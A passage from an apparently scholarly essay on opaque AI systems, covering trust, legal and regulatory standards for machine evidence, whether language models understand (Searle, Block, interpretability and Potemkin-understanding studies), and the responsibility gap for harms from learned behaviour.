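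People may want more from a system than reliability, even when they have good evidence of it. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, argue that opaque AI undermines doctors' knowledge when the stakes are high, although the systems are often very accurate. A doctor might reasonably act on an accurate result without being able to say she knows the diagnosis.

### Who is there to trust?

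Koskinen starts from how scientists depend on one another. Few members of a large research team could check all of its work, so they have to trust their colleagues to be careful and honest. She uses "trust" in the philosopher Annette Baier's demanding sense, which differs from reliance in that trust can be betrayed. A colleague who invents data betrays the team, while a thermometer that breaks only disappoints the people relying on it.

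This view has a simple account of instruments. A biologist who doesn't understand her microscope trusts the people who designed and built it. They do understand it, and they can answer for it. Koskinen's argument is that AI breaks this arrangement:

1. Scientists may depend on an instrument they don't understand only if someone they can trust understands it and takes responsibility for it.
2. Some AI systems have what Humphreys called essential epistemic opacity, which means that nobody with human abilities could know everything relevant to how they reach their results.
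3. So nobody can take full, informed responsibility for these systems, and the AI systems can't take it themselves.
4. Scientists who depend on them are therefore relying blindly, in a way that the accepted account of trust doesn't allow.

Koskinen thinks Durán and Formanek describe actual scientific practice well but leave out trust and responsibility. She isn't telling scientists to stop using AI, but she gives an example of what can go wrong when nobody fully understands a system. In a 2018 paper, Tom Brown and colleagues described a small, brightly coloured printed patch that made image classifiers label almost any scene as a toaster. People learned of this weakness only because somebody deliberately attacked the classifiers, and even then the reason for it was not entirely clear.

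Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, rejects the first premise and offers AlphaFold2, the 2020 version of Google DeepMind's protein program, as a counterexample. Ortmann argues that scientists need trustworthy researchers who have properly tested a network and good empirical evidence that it is reliable in a given context, but don't need anyone who understands everything it learned in training.

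The way researchers tested AlphaFold2 supports this. Every two years the organisers of the CASP competition collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental results. In 2020 AlphaFold2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100 on a measure of how much of each predicted structure is close to its position in the experimental one. AlphaFold2 also gives a confidence score for each part of a protein, so biologists can see where to treat a prediction cautiously. Its developers warned that they hadn't validated it for predicting the effects of mutations.

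Biologists still have to trust that the organisers kept the answers secret and that the assessors scored the predictions honestly, but they are trusting people who tested the network rather than people who understand it. This seems to answer Koskinen's argument in the case of AlphaFold2, where laboratories can eventually determine whether a prediction was right. This answer works less well for letters, because advisers may disagree about whether a reply was good, and a woman who gets bad advice about her boiler may never find out that it was bad.

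Koskinen also worries about value judgements hidden inside a system. A program that looks for skin cancer might miss fewer cancers but lead to more needless biopsies, and somebody ought to answer for that choice. Developers can choose the score at which the program raises an alarm and defend their choice in public, but they can't defend a trade-off in the weights that nobody has noticed. *Living with Uncertainty*, a reply to Koskinen, argues that developers can still be responsible for how an opaque system processes information, and that research done entirely by people also involves some uncertainty. Both points seem right, though we can at least ask a human researcher what she assumed.

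### Human experts are opaque too

A patient usually can't follow a specialist's reasons, and if Polanyi was right about tacit knowledge, the specialist may not be able to state all of them. Patients often defer to specialists anyway, and most of us think this is reasonable. Some philosophers conclude that opacity is no reason to refuse a reliable AI system similar trust.

Eloïse Boisseau, a philosopher at Aix-Marseille University, criticises this reasoning in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems* (2026). According to the summary on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work, she argues against the idea that experts and AI systems are both "black boxes" and so deserve the same blind trust from non-experts. She grants that both are opaque to some degree, but denies that this makes the two cases alike. In the abstract of a talk at the Collège de France, she also objects to describing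 AI systems as making decisions or issuing diagnoses, as if they were agents.

Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy shows only that AI could be a source of epistemic authority and trust, and was never meant to show that AI is an expert. They argue that Boisseau's objections to the analogy fail, and suggest that AI may be a new kind of case in which something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

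Croce also draws the helpful distinction between expertise and authority, but opacity alone doesn't show that a system has either. A horoscope is opaque to most readers too. If people are right to trust a specialist whose reasoning they can't follow, it must be because they have other evidence about her.

Goldman's 2001 paper lists the evidence a layperson can use to decide whether to trust an expert: how well the expert argues, whether other experts agree, what credentials the expert has, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before. Most of the same evidence exists for a language model, but some of it is worth less. A model can write fluently for either side, so fluent argument is a poor guide to whether it is right. Passing an exam is evidence of a person's wider ability partly because people who can answer exam questions can usually do related things as well,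 and we know less about whether this holds for models.

Agreement between models can also mislead. If three independent advisers are each right 80 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, the majority will be right about 90 per cent of the time. If the advisers are three copies of one model and make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 80 per cent of the time. Human specialists who trained at the same school may share errors too, but usually fewer.

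Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, explains the overlap between instruments and experts without treating AI as an agent. In a traditional instrument, people decide in advance how a signal becomes a measurement, and scientists then judge what the measurement means. A learned instrument derives that conversion from data, so some decisions that scientists used to make, such as which patterns matter and which are noise, happen inside the instrument. Žliobaitė says this blurs the line between instruments and agents because of the work the system does, not because it has intentions or understanding.

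That seems a better way to describe the official's model than insisting that it must be an instrument or an expert. She can test it as she would an instrument and check the arguments in its replies as she would a colleague's. Neither method is as informative as it would be with an ordinary instrument or a colleague, but she can use both.

### Replacing one's own judgement or adding to it

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, compares two views of what the official should do with her own opinion when a model is a better judge of the question than she is. According to AI preemptionism, the output of a recognised authority should replace her own reasons for and against a conclusion. Lange prefers the total evidence view, according to which the official should weigh the output as a further reason along with her own.

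The case for replacement is that a less reliable judge usually makes things worse by interfering. Suppose the model gets 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions right, the official gets 70 per cent right, and their mistakes are independent. In 100 letters they will typically agree on 66. The model will be right in 27 of the 34 disagreements and the official in seven. If she always follows the model, she gets 90 answers right. If she overrules it in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she gets 80.

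Her own opinion is still useful. The model is right about 95 per cent of the time when she agrees with it, but only about 79 per cent when she disagrees. If she forgot what she thought, she would lose the best indication of which letters to show a senior colleague.

Lange argues that AI makes the usual objections to replacement more serious. Because the system is so often right, a user may assume that it already accounts for her reasons when it doesn't. She may also miss signs of trouble, such as hesitation, that she would notice in a person. A doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained diagnosis is left with no reasons for her conclusion.

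These objections apply unevenly to current language models, which often express doubt and readily give reasons. But Rabanser and colleagues' results suggest that on open-ended tasks, a model's expressing doubt may not help the official much.

Lange's own rule is that users should defer to a system with a well-established advantage, but hold back in any of these circumstances:

- the question is outside the area in which people have validated the system;
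- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has independent evidence that the system probably didn't consider.

In practice this is closer to replacement than the name "total evidence" suggests, because in ordinary cases the official defers. The main difference is that she has to keep thinking about the letter herself to notice when one of the exceptions applies. For example, she may remember from a telephone call that the friend never moved into the father's flat. The letter doesn't mention this, so the model's excellent record on letters is no reason to ignore the call.

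### What a court would ask

Courts in the United States already treat instruments and experts differently. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that calls an expert must show that the expert's knowledge will probably help the court, and that the expert has enough facts or data, uses reliable principles and methods, and has applied them reliably to the case. These requirements were written for people, and a lawyer might try to avoid them by offering a machine's output without calling an expert.

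In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 to close this gap, and took public comments until February 2026. On the usual timetable the rule couldn't take effect before December 2027. As published, it would cover machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness, if Rule 702 would apply to the same evidence from a human witness. A judge could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's requirements. The proposal exempts the output of "simple scientific instruments". The drafters' examples include mercury and digital thermometers and the automatic averaging of numbers in a spreadsheet.

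Whether anyone can read a system's program doesn't determine which group it belongs to. A digital thermometer contains code that no juror has seen, but it would be exempt because people rely on thermometers in everyday life. TrueAllele, a human-written program for interpreting mixed DNA samples, does work for which courts expect an expert. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to let a defendant's experts examine its code, which reportedly runs to about 170,000 lines. At ten lines an hour, one person reading full time would need more than eight years to finish.

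Duede's problem would arise in court with a trained model. If a judge asked which principles a network had applied to the facts of the case, usually nobody could say. A party could instead describe how engineers trained the network and how well it did on tests. The draft note advises judges to consider whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar enough to the case at hand. This is close to what a reliabilist would ask, and it also takes account of Duede's concern about tests under the wrong conditions.

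Meeting the standard for expert testimony wouldn't make a machine an expert witness. Lawyers can cross-examine a person about how she reached her opinion, and she risks a perjury charge if she lies. They could also question a language model, but its answers might not describe how it produced the original output. Some critics of the proposal worry that it would encourage parties to offer machine evidence with nobody to cross-examine, though the drafters said they didn't intend this.

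### What a clinician can review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical software to regulate partly by what a clinician can check. In 2016 Congress exempted some software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or certain other signals. It must work with medical information and make recommendations to health professionals, and it must let them "independently review the basis" for those recommendations so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

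FDA guidance recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's method, the data behind it and the results of clinical tests. Under the guidance, the software should also flag relevant information that is missing for a particular patient. The agency relaxed some of its policy in January 2026, including its policy on software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. But clinicians must still be able to review the basis for a recommendation, because the statute requires it.

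MYCIN would probably have met this requirement, because a doctor could type WHY and see the rule it was using, even if the rule left out the medical reason behind it. A network that analyses photographs of the retina does not meet it because it uses images, however readable the network might be.

A language model that recommends an antibiotic is harder to classify. It can list the patient's laboratory results and quote the relevant guideline, and the doctor can check whether the guideline supports the recommendation. But she still doesn't know how the weights produced it. Whether she has reviewed the basis depends on whether "basis" means the evidence for the recommendation or the process that led to it. The evidence seems to matter more for the stated aim, which is that she shouldn't have to rely primarily on the software.

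The FDA also considers that a clinician who has to act urgently may be unable to review a recommendation independently. The same program, with the same weights, could therefore be exempt when a doctor uses it to plan next month's treatment but count as a device when she uses it in an emergency.

Software that fails the test counts as a medical device, like a clinical thermometer, and doesn't gain the legal standing of an expert. The FDA normally wants evidence that new kinds of device work. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, a system that examines retinal photographs for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a specialist having to interpret them. In a trial of 900 people at ten primary-care sites, it detected about 87 per cent of those who had the condition and correctly cleared about 90 per cent of those who didn't.

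A clinic can use these figures without understanding the system's weights. If 100 of its 1,000 diabetic patients have the condition, the system should find about 87 of them and refer about 90 patients without it to a specialist. About half the referrals would be unnecessary, which may be acceptable because a second examination is safe and untreated damage can cause blindness. But the clinic can expect these results only if its patients and cameras resemble those in the trial.

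## Whether success shows understanding

A clinic can rely on a retinal scanner's trial figures without supposing that the scanner understands eyes. A good reply to the taxpayer's letter affects people differently, because many who read it feel that something must have understood her. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. The model gives good replies to letters that nobody anticipated.
2. No rule that anyone wrote down explains why the replies are good.
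3. The best explanation is that the model understands the letters.

It is largely true that the model copes with unanticipated letters, and that no rule people can currently read explains why. When the tax calculator gets a bill right, it succeeds because its programmers understood the law and wrote it down. Nobody wrote down how to answer the letter, so we can't explain the language model's success in the same way.

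A model's success can have explanations other than understanding. The model may have stored a very similar letter with its answer. Or it may rely on thousands of shallow regularities, for example that advice about repairs often follows a mention of a new boiler. Anyone who infers understanding from the lack of a rule in the program must show that understanding explains the success better than these alternatives do. Some philosophers deny that any amount of success could show that a program understands.

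### Searle's room with a very large book

In 1980 John Searle wrote about programs from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. If a man in a restaurant gets a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, a reader can tell he didn't eat it, even if this isn't in the story. Some researchers thought a program that could answer such questions understood the story.

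Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in a story and some questions in Chinese. He matches the characters by their shapes, follows the rules and passes other characters back. The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's. He has done what a computer does when it runs a program, and he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

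The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system but still wouldn't know what any of the characters meant.

The story requires Searle only to carry out each instruction in the rule book, not to see its point. He could do the same with a language model, even though nobody can make sense of its billions of weights. A model with 70 billion weights does roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight for each word or part of a word it produces. If he did one such pair a second without stopping, he would need more than 2,200 years to produce the first word of the reply to the taxpayer. He would very probably say that the size of the book makes no difference, because he would still only be doing arithmetic.

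Size does make it harder to trust what we imagine, though. When we picture a man with one book, we seem to see everything in the room, and none of it understands Chinese. But when he has been multiplying for two thousand years, we can't infer much about the whole process from his ignorance. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland made a similar point in 1990. Someone who waves a magnet in a dark room produces electromagnetic waves, and light consists of such waves, but the room stays dark because he waves it far too slowly. He would be wrong to conclude from this that light can't be electromagnetic. Searle replied that physics explains how waves cause light, while symbols have no causal powers merely as symbols.

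The dispute over Searle's argument remains open, but it doesn't depend on whether anyone can read the program. If he was right, neither the calculator nor the language model understands, and for the same reason. If he was wrong, a program that people can read might also understand.

### A machine that looks everything up

Ned Block's argument, published in 1981, can persuade even people who think some computers could understand. He imagined a judge who types messages to a machine for an hour. The programmers have listed every sensible conversation that could take place in that time. When the judge types A, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with A and sends the next line, B. When the judge then types C, it finds one that begins A, B, C and sends the next line. The machine converses as sensibly as a person, but it only searches a list. Block thought it had no more intelligence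 than a toaster, and that any intelligence it showed was the programmers'.

An obvious objection is that nobody could build this machine. A 100-word letter with ten sensible choices for each word could take 10^100 forms. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so there isn't enough matter for a table with an entry for every letter. A model with 70 billion weights stores only about 10^12 bits. If it does well on truly open-ended input, it must use the same weights for enormous numbers of different letters, so it has to compress what it learned and generalise from it.

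Block had anticipated this objection. He needed only a machine that was possible in principle, because he claimed that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. The objection doesn't refute that claim, but it does show that a real machine's success on open input is evidence about how it works, because such success rules out a complete table.

This is still a long way from understanding. The tax calculator replaces an endless table of bills with one line of arithmetic. A system could also answer many letters by adapting the most similar one in a large collection. A complete table is quite feasible for a fixed test. Denny, the ski instructor, was a small version of Block's machine because he had memorised 10,000 physiology answers.

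### Connections inside a model

Beckmann and Queloz (2025) write in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that sceptics see language models as real-world approximations of Block's machine, but that what researchers have found inside the models makes this increasingly hard to believe. Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to be a grasp of how things are connected, and distinguish three kinds.

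Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It was active for pictures of the bridge and descriptions of it in several languages, and reached its highest values only for that bridge. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked about the model's physical form, the model generated a reply identifying itself as the bridge. State-of-the-world understanding connects such concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes. Principled understanding replaces memorised facts with a general method. Beckmann and Queloz's example is grokking, the delayed improvement that Nanda and colleagues studied in their small network for modular addition.

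Beckmann and Queloz also require a feature to help cause the model's behaviour, as the bridge feature does. They don't claim that models always work like this. The same model may use a general method for one task and a crude shortcut for another, so they recommend asking which mechanism it uses for a particular task. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with a memorised fact about last digits, which seems to fall between a general method and a crude shortcut.

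This is useful evidence against the idea that models only store and repeat text, but "understanding" can mean very little here. An engineer could write the small network's method as a few lines of readable code, and it would be odd to say that the network understood modular addition and the code didn't. Neither could use addition to work out a seating plan, as a child might.

Beckmann and Queloz's approach also reverses the original inference, which began from our inability to read the model. Their evidence comes from the parts that researchers have managed to read. On their view, someone who wanted to show that a model understands boilers would have good reason to want its weights to become readable.

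### What people mean when they say a model knows something

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, is wary of applying words such as "knows" and "believes" to language models. In one example, Alice asks Bob and a chatbot which country lies south of Rwanda, and both answer Burundi. Bob knows that Alice is asking and that his answer will affect what she believes, and he can check the answer against a book or the world. The language model inside the chatbot only produces likely continuations of text. It completes "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star" in the same way, where there is no fact about the world for it to know.

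He distinguishes the bare model from the whole system built around it. He thinks it is a mistake to credit the bare model with beliefs, because it has no access to anything it could check its words against. A whole system could have beliefs in principle, but a simple chatbot doesn't. Current agents search for documents and run programs to test them, so they are no longer simple in this sense. But looking up a statute is still very different from living in a world where one has to pay tax.

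Shanahan has since developed this view. In 2023 he, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggested that a chatbot plays a character, in which case "it knows" may describe that character. In a 2024 note he wrote that readers had wrongly taken the earlier paper to be reductionist, when he was concerned with how people use words.

Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) argue in *Large Language Models*, their reply to Shanahan, that a simple training task doesn't limit a model to learning simple things. To predict that "Amsterdam" comes after "The capital city of the Netherlands is", a model may learn to group words into phrases and to relate countries to their capitals. Similarly, students may be rewarded only for their exam marks, but some learn the subject to get them. Van Dijk and colleagues treat understanding as something we attribute to other people because it helps us predict their behaviour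 without knowing how their brains work. They ask when it would be reasonable to attribute it to language models for the same purpose.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, are much more sceptical. They describe text generation as a random walk from word to word, guided by learned probabilities. They think making models larger only makes them more fluent, without giving them beliefs or a model of the world. This describes the output fairly, but it doesn't explain how a model computes the probabilities, and people also speak one word at a time. Lindsey and colleagues found features for Texas and for preeclampsia that helped determine Haiku's next words, though neither was mentioned in the prompt. This counts against the claim that a model tracks only which words go together, though it doesn't show that Haiku had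 beliefs.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik calls language models a cultural technology, like libraries and printing presses, because they let people use what others have written but are not agents. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this view bibliotechnism. One objection is that language models write meaningful sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a new sentence can get its meaning from the human text the model learned from.

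Lederman and Mahowald find new names harder to explain on the library view. Suppose the official asks a model to invent short names for the people and places in a complicated case. It calls the father's flat "Larch" and uses the name correctly for the rest of the conversation. No earlier author used "Larch" for this flat, so it is hard to see which human text the reference comes from. A defender of the library view could point to the official's request, but they argue that this explanation soon becomes more complicated than saying the model has beliefs and intentions.

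They conclude that if interpretationism is true, such cases are evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Interpretationism is roughly the view that a system has beliefs if attributing them is the best way to make sense of its behaviour. But Block meant his machine as a counterexample to such views, since attributing beliefs to it would make excellent sense of its conversation. An interpretationist must either accept that the machine has beliefs or add a condition about what happens inside the system.

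### Defining a concept and using it

If we attribute understanding in order to predict behaviour, researchers can test those predictions. We usually expect a person who explains a concept correctly to be able to use it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) checked whether this holds for language models.

Mancoridis and colleagues start from the fact that people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a limerick has six lines, for example, will write six-line limericks and reject correct ones. A few well-chosen questions are therefore enough to catch most human misunderstandings. If a model can answer those questions and still get the concept wrong in ways that no person would, passing the test doesn't show that it understands. They call the model's apparent understanding "potemkin understanding", after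 the sham villages of Russian legend.

The researchers chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and asked seven models to define each one. The definitions were right 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, they gave it three more tasks: to say whether something was an example of the concept, to produce an example under set constraints, and to edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. They doubled the error rates for the first task, which had yes-or-no answers, so that random guessing would score 1. The table gives the rates before doubling.

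| Model | Errors in recognising examples (guessing gives 50%) | Errors in producing examples | Errors in editing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |

GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write lines that followed it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme.

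In another test, models produced an example or non-example of a concept and then, in a separate request, judged which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32 per cent of the time, while o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, did so only 1.5 per cent of the time. But when o3-mini wrote new questions on a topic, answered them and marked its own answers, its marks were wrong about a third of the time.

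These gaps are large, but the comparison with people is weaker than it looks. Mancoridis and colleagues judged from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make these mistakes. An error rate for people on the same questions would be more convincing. Many students can recite the definition of Pareto optimality, one of the game-theory concepts, but then misapply it. The newest models tested also date from early 2025, so these figures don't show how often Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra would fail in the same way.

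### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force proportional to the product of two bodies' masses divided by the square of the distance between them. His law also covers falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the law that explains them.

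Researchers trained a network with 109 million weights, of the type used in language models, on the simulated orbits of planets in ten million solar systems. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, giving it the true force for 1 per cent of the positions in our solar system. It predicted the forces at the other positions poorly.

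They repeated this with thousands of solar systems, and used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. For five samples of the network's predictions, the program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m)), where m is one of the two masses, so the distance between the bodies made no difference. The task was feasible, since the program recovered Newton's law every time when the researchers gave the true positions, speeds and masses to a very simple method that relies on the most similar known cases.

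Researchers found a likely reason for such gaps between success and understanding by studying the board game Othello. They trained networks to predict moves, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong but still gave the right list of legal moves. The networks seemed to have learned only as much about the board as they needed to predict the next move.

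In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure with gravity to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate word. Before training, the network represented neighbouring intervals as no more alike than distant ones, and it never learned an accurate map of space. Liu and colleagues instead gave small networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added random errors to the positions during training so that the networks learned to cope with their own small mistakes.

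They then varied how many past positions a network could use. Newton's law needs only two, because the next position is approximately

2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is now. Suppose a planet moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in a time step of 0.2, and the sun, at (0, 0), gives it an acceleration of 1 towards itself. Its next position is about (2 − 0.980 − 0.04, 0.199), or (0.980, 0.199), which is on the same circular orbit.

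When the network's input was two positions, Liu and colleagues could read the gravitational force off its activations almost perfectly. With 100 positions, they could read the force less accurately but the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly. So the shorter history led to something like Newton's account, and the longer one to something like Kepler's. The network with the longer history also made better long-range predictions, because its method was less sensitive to small errors, even though most physicists would consider Kepler's account less deep.

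Liu and colleagues show that a network can contain the right quantities, but they didn't repeat Vafa and colleagues' test of whether it uses them for a new task. They also knew which quantities to look for. All these networks are tiny and were trained only on orbits.

Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller test on three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). For each of five solar systems, the models received 450 positions, with the true size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict it at the others. The instructions didn't identify these numbers as forces. Most of the results were poor, although such models can easily state Newton's law. This is weaker evidence than the experiment on the small network, because a physics student might also fail to guess what an unlabelled column of numbers meant.

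### Right actions and wrong reasons

In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) ran a related test on newer models, giving Claude Opus 4.5 two engineering tasks and checking the main results with GPT-5.2. In each round, the model received measurements, gave a diagnosis, chose a change and received the result. Chacón Sartori recorded how often the change helped and how often the measurements moved as the model's explanation implied.

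| Job | The change helped | The explanation matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Making compiled programs run faster | 72% | 41% |
| Improving the training of a small image network | 60% | 90% |

In the programming job, the model had only rough, indirect measurements of what the processor was doing. For one program, it proposed a change to reduce failed searches of the processor's fast memory. The program ran up to 1.3 per cent faster, but the rate of failed searches stayed at about 22.2 per cent. In the training job, the model had direct access to the relevant errors. It correctly identified that a new training method had made the process unstable, but its remedy raised the error from 0.77 to 1.17.

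Chacón Sartori argues that understanding requires acting correctly because of a correct explanation, and that language models lack this connection. The programming results support this fairly well, since the model often succeeded for reasons other than the ones it gave. The training results are less persuasive. Doctors often diagnose diseases they can't cure, and a failed remedy doesn't show that the doctor ignored her own diagnosis. A more direct test would be to change the model's explanation and see whether its choice of action changed too.

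There are also reasons to be cautious about the numbers. Chacón Sartori allows for errors of 10 to 15 percentage points in the figures for explanations, and the two jobs differ in many ways besides what the model can see. In a side experiment that varied how much of its history the model could use, changes helped only 33 per cent of the time on average even in the best condition, so the 72 per cent may depend heavily on the set-up. Chacón Sartori claims only to show that explanation and success can each occur without the other, not how often this happens.

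### Understanding of what, and how much

None of these experiments supports a single answer for language models as a group. A model may connect a dozen descriptions of a bridge and use the right intermediate step to name a state capital, yet fail to write in a rhyme scheme it can define. People are uneven too, but in ways we know better. It seems more accurate to say what a model understands, and to what extent, than to say whether it understands.

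The official can find out a good deal about this from her own letters. She could change the new boiler to a swimming pool, or the low rent to a market rent, and see whether the advice changes as the law requires. She could also change the month of the funeral, where that makes no legal difference, and see whether the advice stays the same. She could ask the model to explain the difference between a repair and an improvement, then to sort forty builders' bills. If it does well on the bills but badly on questions about who lives where, she has learned that it grasps repairs better than residence.

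A model that passed all these tests might still not understand anything in Searle's sense, and no number of letters would settle whether it did. But it would have the kind of understanding that lets her predict how it will handle the next boiler. She could give the same tests to a model whose weights researchers had fully explained and would mark its answers the same way.

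## Who answers for behaviour nobody wrote down

Even a model that does well on the official's tests will answer some letters incorrectly. Suppose its reply leads the woman with the café job to think she has nothing to declare, and a year later she gets a fine. An investigator could trace a mistake in the tax calculator to a faulty line and the person who typed it, but nobody typed the sentence that misled her. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that we cannot fairly hold anyone responsible for some harms of this sort.

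### The argument for a gap

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We can fairly hold a person responsible only for what she controls, and control requires that she know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives.
2. When a machine learns, neither its maker nor its user can predict or control each thing it does.
3. People won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the work.
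4. So there will be harms for which we can't fairly hold anyone responsible.

Matthias thinks the operating manual determines who is responsible for what an ordinary machine does. By describing what the machine will do, the manual passes control from the maker to the user. Someone who burns down her house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode. But no manual can list everything a learning machine will come to do.

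One of his examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Another is a robot pet that learns to gallop because this saves battery power, and then runs into a small child.

Matthias makes the same distinction as the thesis about tools and experts. People can inspect and correct the rules in an expert system, but they can't interpret a network's weights directly. He writes that errors in a conventional program are always the programmer's. This overestimates how well programmers can foresee what their programs will do. None of the people who wrote the warning program at Thule foresaw that the radar would pick up echoes from the moon.

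He was also thinking of machines that keep learning while they work. A language model's weights usually stay fixed during use, so people can test the same model they will rely on and learn more about it than he supposed, though they still can't tell which letter it will get wrong.

### Knowing the kind of harm

People often foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the act that causes it. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) give the example of a cat that likes pushing things off tables. Its owners can't be sure that it will push a particular mug, but they know enough to put the mugs away.

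Martin Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, argues in a recent paper that people can be responsible for known kinds of AI failure even if they can't predict every output, according to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who’s to blame for a rogue AI*.

Courts have reasoned this way for a long time. In 1958 Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in while an eight-year-old boy was playing there, and the explosion burned him badly. The explosion was unforeseeable, but in 1963 the House of Lords held the Post Office liable because anyone could foresee that a child might burn himself on a lamp.

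The revenue office could know a good deal in this sense. If it sends out 20,000 replies a year, and tests suggest that one in 500 contains a serious error, it can expect about 40 people to get seriously bad advice, though it can't tell which ones. A hospital that knows how many patients catch infections on its wards ought to do something about it, even if it can't tell who will be next. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge in a footnote, rightly pointing out that knowing 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best is no guarantee against errors, but we don't normally demand a guarantee before we hold people responsible.

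Control doesn't always require prediction either. An engineer could give the lift a written rule to send a car to anyone who has waited five minutes. She still wouldn't know how the lift would behave that morning, but the executive would get to his meeting. A speed limit on the robot pet would protect the child in much the same way.

### The decision to use the machine

Somebody also decides to use the machine. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without advertising their dangers, but calls this a different point. For the person who suffers the harm, it may be the main point. The woman with the fine is complaining that the office sent out its replies without reading them, and she has little reason to care how the model arrived at its wording.

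Matthias answers that we can't do without these machines. The best example is a system that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer by accepting more false alarms. Matthias concludes that the programmer, having done the best anyone could, isn't responsible for the false alarms. He seems right that the programmer isn't to blame, but the designers made this trade-off deliberately and can explain it to a healthy patient who spent a month thinking she had cancer.

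The need for learning machines also varies. Nobody needs a robot pet that changes how it walks, and the revenue office could have people check every reply if taxpayers were willing to wait longer.

Hilbert sorts the human decisions behind an AI system into five layers: the objective, the training, the deployment, the user's instructions and the care people take afterwards. In the tax case, the developer may have rewarded replies that readers liked, which could favour confident ones. The office chose to use the model for letters about rent, the official forgot to paste in the second page, and nobody looked into the complaints that arrived in March. All these people could have acted differently, though none could have predicted the sentence. Listing the decisions doesn't settle how much each one mattered.

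### Employers and dog owners

People can already be legally liable for conduct that nobody specified or predicted. An employer usually has to pay for the wrongs her employees commit in the course of their work, even if she chose and supervised them carefully. In many places a dog's owner has to pay if it bites someone, whether or not she was careless, and dogs learn from experience too.

A language model is more like a dog than an employee here. An employee who injures a customer has broken a duty of her own, and her employer pays for that wrong. A language model has no legal duties, so it commits no wrong of its own that the company could be liable for.

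Dog owners know in advance that they will be liable for harm they couldn't control, and they can buy insurance or choose a safer pet. This weakens an objection Matthias could make, that holding people liable for what they couldn't control is exactly the injustice he is worried about.

### Causing, answering, deserving blame and paying

Being responsible for a harm can mean at least four things. The first is causing it, as a storm can. The second is being answerable for it, which means owing other people an explanation and some effort to put things right. The third is being blameworthy, which means deserving resentment or punishment. The fourth is being liable, which means having to pay.

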